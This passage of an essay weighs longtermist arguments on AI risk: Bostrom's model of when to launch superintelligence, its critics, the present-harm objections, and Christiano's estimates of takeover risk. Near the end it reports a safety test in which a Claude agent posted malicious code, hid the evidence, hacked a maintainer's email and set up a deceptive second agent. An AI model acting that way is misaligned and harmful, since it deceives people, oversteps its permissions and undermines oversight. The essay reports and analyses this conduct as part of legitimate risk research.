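The prospect of replacement makes *r* high for some projects. If machines have a 0.1 percent chance of taking power each year, and would undo earlier human reforms, then *r* is at least 0.001 for any such reform. That is too high for the long-term option to win with Tarsney's cautious numbers, even if people reach the stars. Improving a parliament could still do much good for a few centuries, but its effects on people a million years from now would depend on what the machines kept. Influencing the machines' values might be the exception, if they preserved those values through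 every copy and upgrade.

Tarsney's uncertainty about *r* strengthens the longtermist case. If there is a one in a thousand chance of expansion into space, and a one in a thousand chance that *r* is then at most one in a million, the long-term option is about 47 times as good on average. But the donor's choice then depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, in which the donation still has only a tiny chance of making a difference.

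Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill consider this problem one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

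They reply that refusing such gambles also has odd consequences. In a long series of gambles, each could be very slightly less likely to succeed than the last but offer a far bigger prize. Someone who takes the first and refuses the last must at some point turn down a far bigger prize because of a tiny drop in probability. They also point out that spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is not so extreme, since cyclists wear helmets to reduce risks of one in a million. This comparison works better for governments than for individuals, because someone who gives $10,000 has about a one in ten billion chance of making the difference.

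### Not knowing whether we help or harm

Shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday slightly alters the traffic, which can change when a couple conceives and therefore who is born. Five hundred years later, one of that child's descendants might be a tyrant. Shopping on Wednesday is just as likely to produce a tyrant, so the possibilities cancel out and give no reason to prefer either day, even though such distant effects seem to leave us clueless about whether any action is good.

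Cluelessness is more troubling when the arguments on each side are different and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that longtermists in the Middle Ages would probably not have thought of promoting science and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. People trying to shape AI today could be making a similar mistake. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, but the company's release of ChatGPT in 2022 helped start a race among its competitors. It is still hard to say whether founding the company made the distant future better or worse.

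Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on the evidence they have, and that it would be too pessimistic to think safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This seems right for work that directly tests whether an AI deceives its users. It is less convincing for founding a company or campaigning for a law, because it is hard to foresee how other people will react.

Some philosophers think we should respond to such ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would include probabilities so low that $100 spent on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives. But a critic could include the possibility that the money does harm. If some reasonable probabilities make the spending harmful on balance and others make it beneficial, the calculation can't settle whether to spend the money.

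They suggest that a society could act despite the uncertainty by paying for research into which projects would help, or by saving money until it knows more. Some funds last a long time. Texas founded its Permanent School Fund in 1854, and it still existed in 2021. If such funds had a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it would have had only about a one in thirty chance of lasting that long. But people remember the funds that survived more easily than those that failed, so such funds may look safer than they are. Saving would also be a poor plan if machines were about to take control of the money.

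### Why high risk can make safety worth less

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential. David Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing this risk often matters less, rather than more, when the risk is higher, because people who survive one dangerous century still have to survive the next.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v*, and each brings the same risk *r* of extinction. If people make it through this century, they can expect *v*/*r* in total, counting the century they have just survived. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises their chance of getting through it by *fr*. The benefit is therefore

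*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the risk is 20 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2 percent, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but the future is worth 50 centuries, so the gain doesn't change. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century.

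Thorstad also tries a model in which later centuries are more valuable, for instance because more people are alive, and each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 present centuries if the risk is 0.2 percent a century, but only 4.5 present centuries if it is 20 percent. So someone who thinks humanity is in great danger has less reason to expect astronomical benefits from reducing that danger now.

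Under the simplest model, Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI no longer give astronomical numbers, but they still partly support the case for longtermism. With ten billion lives a century and a 20 percent risk each century, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives. If, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, it saves 500,000 lives on average, at $2,000 each, which is half the price of saving a life with mosquito nets.

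Thorstad allows one exception. If the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, humanity can expect a very long future once it survives the dangerous period. He compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and can then expect a long life, with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to stay safe, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do. In his model, if the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

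He doubts that the danger will fall so quickly. Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety, but his model assumes that consumption creates the danger. The threats from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology instead. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars.

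Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one authority in charge of every other risk. That possibility matters a great deal for the question of replacement, because a superintelligence might take power only once and then hold it for millions of years. The risk would be concentrated in that one transition, and influencing it could have very long-lasting effects.

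*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions how high the continuing risk of extinction is. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a well-known estimate of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally credible, humanity's expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. Nearly all of that comes from the lower risk estimate. The reply also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability that people will survive for a billion years.

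### Which objections reach the practical reasons

Most of these objections apply only to the claim that the far future should dominate our choices. Someone who discounts at 3 percent a year still gives a benefit in 50 years 23 percent of its full weight. Today's children will be middle-aged by then, so it matters whether a ban on superintelligence would still be working. Thorstad's models and the worry about fanaticism concern how much good people can do by protecting a vast future. Writing good property laws before machines can own anything makes sense even without a vast future. Thorstad himself allows that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

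The difficulty of prediction affects the practical reasons too. If experts predict little better than chance beyond five years, a detailed plan for AI in 2100 will probably be wrong. But preparing doesn't always require knowing what will happen. A town can build a sea wall without knowing the year of the flood, as long as it has some idea of how high the water might rise. Likewise, a government can make sure people can switch off the AI systems running its power grid without knowing which one will fail or when.

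## Counting only people alive today: Nick Bostrom's timing calculation

Someone who cares only about people alive today still has to decide how soon they want superintelligence. It might kill those people, but it might also cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom tries to work out which launch date would give existing people the most life. He ignores everyone born later, so his approach is narrower than most person-affecting views, which also count future people who will exist whatever we do.

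Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who refuses to play stays safe. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient but may also save them from an otherwise early death.

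### How much risk is worth taking

Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

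(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The result depends mainly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved very hard to stop, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to one third. That is still a far greater risk than most people would accept for 20 more years.

Bostrom told a reader that average life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, but that he did not mean a risk that high was "acceptable". He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A later version of his model allows for this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, which lengthens many of the best delays but doesn't change the overall pattern.

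### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

People could also launch superintelligence later, once safety research had made it less dangerous. If the risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But with 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people will die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. Those deaths, 2 percent of everyone alive today, offset the lower risk, so people gain almost nothing by waiting.

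The exact answer in Bostrom's model is a delay of

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)]

years, where *p* is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls (0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). The yearly death rate is *m* before a successful launch and *n* afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. In the example above, the answer is eight months. Other starting points give these delays:

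| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

When safety research is very slow, people die while waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that there is no reason to wait any longer. The longest delays come in between, and only if the risk starts out high. (Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that to be a misprint.)

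The reader who found the misprint also worried that a society repeating the calculation every year would always conclude that it should wait, because some living people would always have decades left. That would be true only if the risk stayed the same. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a fixed level, which is 19 percent if safety improves by 10 percent a year and 3.4 percent if it improves by 50 percent. Each year of progress therefore brings the launch closer. But Bostrom sees a related danger. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to delay the launch.

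### Discounting, better lives and a late pause

With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years count as about 18. This lowers the highest risk worth taking for an immediate launch, if the alternative is never to launch, from 97 percent to 44 percent. If the risk is 50 percent now and falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If the risk stays at 50 percent, it is best never to launch.

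A better life after the launch, however, justifies taking more risk. If it is twice as good as life now, the limit goes back up to 72 percent and the 29-year delay disappears. But people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so it can't justify every risk. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, it is worth waiting whenever the risk is above 34 percent, however good life afterwards would be.

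Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test that system and use it in the research. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. Once it is ready, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for three and a half months, then 25 percent for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years, which cuts the remaining risk almost in half. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up his advice to develop the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

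The 1.3-year figure follows directly from Bostrom's assumption that fast progress ends at that point, and nobody has measured these rates. A pause would plausibly be most useful when there is something to test, but it would also be hardest to maintain then, because developers would be close to an enormous reward. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use its own lead for the pause, but he estimates that lead at only a few months, so a pause of more than a year would probably need its rivals' agreement.

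He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research could move to military projects or less cooperative countries, or chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. One reader objected that many items on this list describe pauses that fail, so they don't count against a pause that works. That is fair, but governments can't be sure in advance whether a pause will work. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

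### The same numbers with a longer horizon

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and gave nearly the opposite advice. Delaying space settlement would waste an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would waste all of them. If civilization could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

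The formula from the 2026 paper shows why the advice changes. In all three rows of this table, the risk from superintelligence is 20 percent now and falls by 10 percent a year. The rows differ only in the loss from each year of waiting.

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of existing people | 2.5% of them die | 8 months | 19% |
| Humanity's whole future, with other dangers | 0.1% chance of extinction | 29 years | 0.9% |
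| A billion-year future, with no other dangers | One billionth of the future | 160 years | About 1 in 100 million |

For existing people, every death before the launch is a permanent loss, but humanity as a whole replaces those who die, so waiting harms it only if something else might destroy everyone first. The second row assumes that a successful superintelligence would end those other dangers. The last row also assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace for 160 years, which is very optimistic. Everyone now alive would die before that launch unless medicine greatly extended their lives.

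Many positions lie between these two. The reader who rebuilt the model supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The best delay in the first row then rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 6 percent. Existing people could still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average, so the sacrifice is modest in the model's terms. The advice to hurry therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight.

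### What people want besides more years

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent, although he names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his own thinking about AI. He acknowledges that Bostrom openly limits the paper to existing people, but holds him responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and leaving the rest for a future that may never come. Bostrom admits that he planned to include future generations, dropped them because the paper was getting too long, and might never return to them. He says he wouldn't endorse a purely person-affecting view, but thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated morality.

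Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, a calculation that adds up years of life doesn't measure what existing people want. He notes, too, that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban.

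The comparison with surgery is weakest here. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people and risks all their lives. When Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a decision whoever ends up making it, which is true but doesn't settle who should be allowed to make it.

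Kulveit also pointed out that people want things that life-years leave out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that goes on, and a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that parents worried about their children may want a later launch, while children worried about their ageing parents may want an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. He added that AI could explain the world better, and that most people already use devices they don't understand.

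The first reply works for relatives who are already alive, but not for a woman who hopes to have grandchildren one day or for anyone who wants humanity to continue. Bostrom would leave the last wish to a separate analysis of existential risk. But existing people have that wish, so an analysis of what is good for them could include it without counting future people.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked readers to imagine earlier generations reasoning in the same way, such as a medieval king who believed that a ritual had a 10 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90 percent chance of killing them all. On average, the ritual would give people 140 years, far more than they could otherwise expect, so by the simple calculation he should have gone ahead. Habryka also thinks almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived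 happily until they died.

Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for people alive now, and often leave their debts to later generations. This shows that voters care more about themselves than about their descendants, but they may still care whether they have any. A reader who liked the paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But someone can think that killing most of humanity is nearly as bad as killing all of it and still refuse to risk either.

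### Who gets the extra years

In the simple calculation, everyone gets the same 1,400 years. One LessWrong reader supposed that only about 3,000 billionaires would get them. The average for all eight billion people would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 percent to about 1 in 78,000. Only very unequal gains would lower the limit that much. If 1 percent of people got the extra years, it would still be 25 percent, and if half did, it would be 94 percent. These limits are based on averages, though, and for anyone who gets no extra years, any risk at all makes the launch a bad deal.

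The reader who rebuilt the model noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In that case, the simple calculation would favour killing up to 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that his simplest model leaves out fairness, and that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead. Even so, the example shows that we can learn little from an average about whether a choice is right.

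Superintelligence could also leave many people worse off than dead. A reader, cousin_it, feared that powerful people would control the machines and keep everyone else in servitude permanently. Bostrom's main models include only death and a longer life at least as good as today's. Centuries of misery would be as strong a reason against a launch as centuries of happiness are for one, so even a fairly small chance of such misery could change the result.

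Even if everyone gained equally, people would disagree about when to launch. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay for the average person is 9.4 years. Putting other life expectancies into the same formula gives about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch.

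Better medicine could remove much of this conflict. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence, they could expect a 50-year wait to age them by less than ten years at today's rate. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would greatly change his results. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early.

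### The short-term case for caution

Other researchers have counted mainly present people and argued for much more spending on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for areas like road safety. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. A programme that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone.

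Shulman and Thornley think this is a better basis for policy than longtermism, which could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept. They also think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their argument doesn't rely on counting future generations, but it does depend on finding programmes that lower the risk.

The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a threat that might have killed about 0.3 percent of its people. By standard estimates of the value of a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If that risk were spread over 20 years, spending 5 percent of output each year could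 be worthwhile. Not all such spending would work, but in most of the cases Jones modelled, the best amount was at least 1 percent of output a year, even when he placed no value on future generations.

Bostrom cites an earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), on how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth. The paper's answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone who is already comfortable has little reason to risk death for a second house. But if AI also makes people live longer, they should accept much more risk, because they would have more time to enjoy what they have.

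These results are compatible with Bostrom's, because a government can pay for more safety research without delaying any cures. In Bostrom's model, if the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch now, which gives people 700 years on average. If more research made the risk fall by 10 percent a year, the best choice would be to wait about nine years, which would give people about 910 years on average. An extra 210 years for everyone alive would justify a huge research budget, even for someone with no interest in later generations.

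So a short horizon can favour either speed or caution, depending on the other assumptions. For example, with a 3 percent discount rate, a 50 percent risk that never falls and no improvement in the quality of life, people who care only about themselves should never launch superintelligence. A long horizon can also favour speed. If humanity faced a 2.5 percent chance of extinction every year without superintelligence, and a successful launch would end that danger, then someone who counted all future generations would wait only about five months in the example with a 20 percent risk.

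## Whether talk of the far future distracts from present harm

Bostrom and Jones can leave future generations out of their calculations, but they still write about a superintelligence that nobody has built. Some critics reject the whole subject because they think AI already harms people and that talk of future machines makes those people easier to ignore.

### The case for starting with present harm

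In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that people who debate whether a future machine might wipe out humanity aren't discussing the software that controls Amazon warehouse workers' movements today. He thinks regulators have adopted the same focus. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination, but it put its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, fund research on superintelligence, and the money and prestige draw young researchers to the field.

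O'Sullivan also thinks these stories serve the companies that tell them. Executives who warn that AI could destroy the world while they build it can present themselves as its reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and little interference. A forecast of human-level AI in five to 20 years helps them because it is near enough to attract money but too far away for anyone to have to answer for it yet. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, they mean "you can’t stop us." People who believe the technology is coming anyway stop asking whether anyone should build it.

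Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers had made a similar objection in March 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute cited their work in a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) replied that the letter ignored harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. It described the race to build larger systems as "not a preordained path" but a series of decisions made for profit. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

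The objection that talk of the far future distracts from present harm is a strong one. A parliament has time for only a few AI laws a year, so any time it spends on the year 3000 is taken from problems that AI is causing now. The victims of present harms can explain what would help them. The benefit of planning for the far future is very doubtful, because nobody knows whether machines will take over or which laws would prevent it.

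The argument about money is weaker than it looks, because far more money goes into developing AI than into work on its risks. By O'Sullivan's account, Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than 400 times the $30 million a year that the main foundation working on AI risk was spending when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. Still, $30 million a year is a lot to university departments, and it could easily change what a doctoral student chooses to study.

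The executive order is not a very good example either. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay, and that ended the parts about discrimination as well as the parts about large models. In that case, opponents of regulation hurt both causes more than the causes hurt each other.

O'Sullivan's argument about the companies' interests is stronger, at least where the companies claim that the outcome is inevitable. If nothing can stop the machines, there is no point in regulating the people who build them. But a warning that machines might take over *unless people act* is a reason for regulation, and some people who give that warning want to ban the companies' main product. Concerns about the far future and about present harm can also overlap. Gebru and colleagues complain that AI concentrates power, which is also how gradual disempowerment might begin.

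### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether alarming news about AI makes people care less about its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each sample was balanced by gender and political views.

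Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate problems such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

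The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
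| Immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, but it didn't recur in the larger third one. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their results because three or four of that many tests would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

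This is good evidence against one version of the objection, but O'Sullivan's objection is mostly a different one. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which may affect people differently from years of news coverage. They could also give every problem a high score, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, so their results don't show whether officials, donors or researchers neglect present harms. They also asked about the likelihood of harms over the next ten years, not about who will run the world in a thousand. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

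Other research suggests that the public is not easily distracted this way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public involvement, while concern rises when messages address near-term harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. So people who care mainly about the distant future have a practical reason to talk about the present. Britain's House of Lords also resisted distraction, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not draw policymakers away from more immediate issues, though its committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

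### Planning for decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more constructive case for a shorter horizon. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and the time people take to adopt the products. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people still in control.

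"AI as Normal Technology" deliberately looks no further ahead, arguing that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. This is a good reason to avoid detailed forecasts, but some long-run questions don't need any. In 1863, long before electronic computers existed, Samuel Butler worried that people would become unable to do without machines.

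Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust probability estimates for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They compare the danger to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More observations settled whether it was on course to hit. The true risk of machines with unintended goals seizing power might similarly turn out to be zero. But the astronomers were right to keep watching until they knew, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI.

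In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. An email filter that catches fraudulent messages is useful whether a person or an AI wrote them. Their "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops, include more technical expertise in government, compulsory reporting of accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. A government can adopt all of these without deciding when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive.

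### How the predictions stand at the end of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, as it does in chess. That prediction already looks doubtful for mathematics. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about either prediction, since an election, unlike a proof, depends partly on chance.

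Their prediction of slow adoption has done better. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that AI now wrote nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies still needed software engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the AI safety researcher, Patel (2026) discussed why revenue growth was slowing when METR, an independent evaluator, said that AI progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if methods improve much faster than people can put them to use. But less than two years have passed since their essay, too little time to confirm a forecast about decades.

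Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to find badly behaved systems through testing before giving them important work. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share their work. The agent then hid the evidence and hacked the email of the person who maintained the software. It also set up a second agent, which posed as a user and tried to convince that person that the first agent's request was reasonable. The testers did discover this, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but the agent still hacked someone's email during the test.

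Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since added an important condition, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself without human help. The condition is honest, but it excludes the case that worries his opponents most. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he previously thought it would take most of a decade. One of his reasons is METR's three-month study inside Anthropic, which he cites as evidence that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research.

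Narayanan answers that the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory, so no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. He does take self-improvement seriously as a threat to human control, and thinks regulators should focus on AI research done without people. His disagreement with Patel is largely about speed. Spreading over forty years, as electricity did, would be slow for a company waiting for a return on its investment, but it would still leave AI plenty of time to change who holds power over the next thousand years.

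### If the danger is only a few years away

Other critics think the long view is too relaxed. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In such a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

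Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. This is fairly consistent with the estimate of an even chance over three years, which is equivalent to a steady 21 percent a year. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) said Christiano had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, so he isn't just repeating an old prediction.

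O'Sullivan might reply that Christiano has just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and that such warnings make the company look important. But Christiano also wants the leading laboratories to pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now". Stronger security would protect OpenAI's secrets from its rivals, but it would be strange for someone promoting an AI company to ask for a pause.

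If Christiano is right, there seems to be little reason to work on the far future now. His even odds alone don't make such work pointless, because they only halve the chance that it will matter. The stronger argument is that if people stay in control through the next few years, they will have centuries to study the far future and will probably know much more than we do, and if they lose control, their conclusions won't matter.

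The best reply is that some long-run questions can't wait, because people will settle them in a hurry whether or not they have thought about them. Christiano himself warned in September of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He also thinks many people could die, and that risk is reason enough to act urgently without considering the distant future. Thinking about the distant future is more useful for choosing between urgent measures, since some are much harder to undo than others.

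In an emergency, a government could take over every large data centre permanently, or under a law that lapses after two years unless parliament renews it. The second version would work just as quickly and give later politicians a regular chance to end the arrangement, though they might not take it. The British Parliament brought back income tax for three years in 1842 and has been renewing it ever since. But it is easier to let a law lapse than to repeal one while the people who benefit from it are in power.

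The same problem arises in AI laboratories. Christiano doubts that any single existing method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. If they do, choices they make within a few months could shape their successors for centuries. Developers would need to decide beforehand which of those choices people must be able to change later. Making that decision would take some time away from the immediate work. If a takeover were months away, a crude measure with no end date might still be better than a careful one that came too late.

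### Transparency and open models

Concerns about present harm and about the far future both support making AI companies disclose more about their systems and legally protecting employees who report dangers. Gebru and colleagues want companies to document their training data and the design of their models, so that the public can hold them responsible for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor say that transparency reduces risk whatever AI turns out to be like. Christiano fears that developers and governments might not notice problems in time. Over time, the same records could show how many decisions people were handing to machines, which David Duvenaud wants societies to track. People with these different concerns would still disagree about what companies should disclose, since a list of the books in a model's training data doesn't show whether the model deceives its testers.

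Concerns about concentrated power and about uncontrollable AI lead to conflicting policies on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights gives competitors, independent researchers and small countries the same tools as the leading companies, which helps if the main danger is that a few companies will use AI to dominate everyone else. But if the main danger is a machine that nobody can control, publishing the weights puts it within reach of the most careless user. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no compromise removes this conflict. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, but being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

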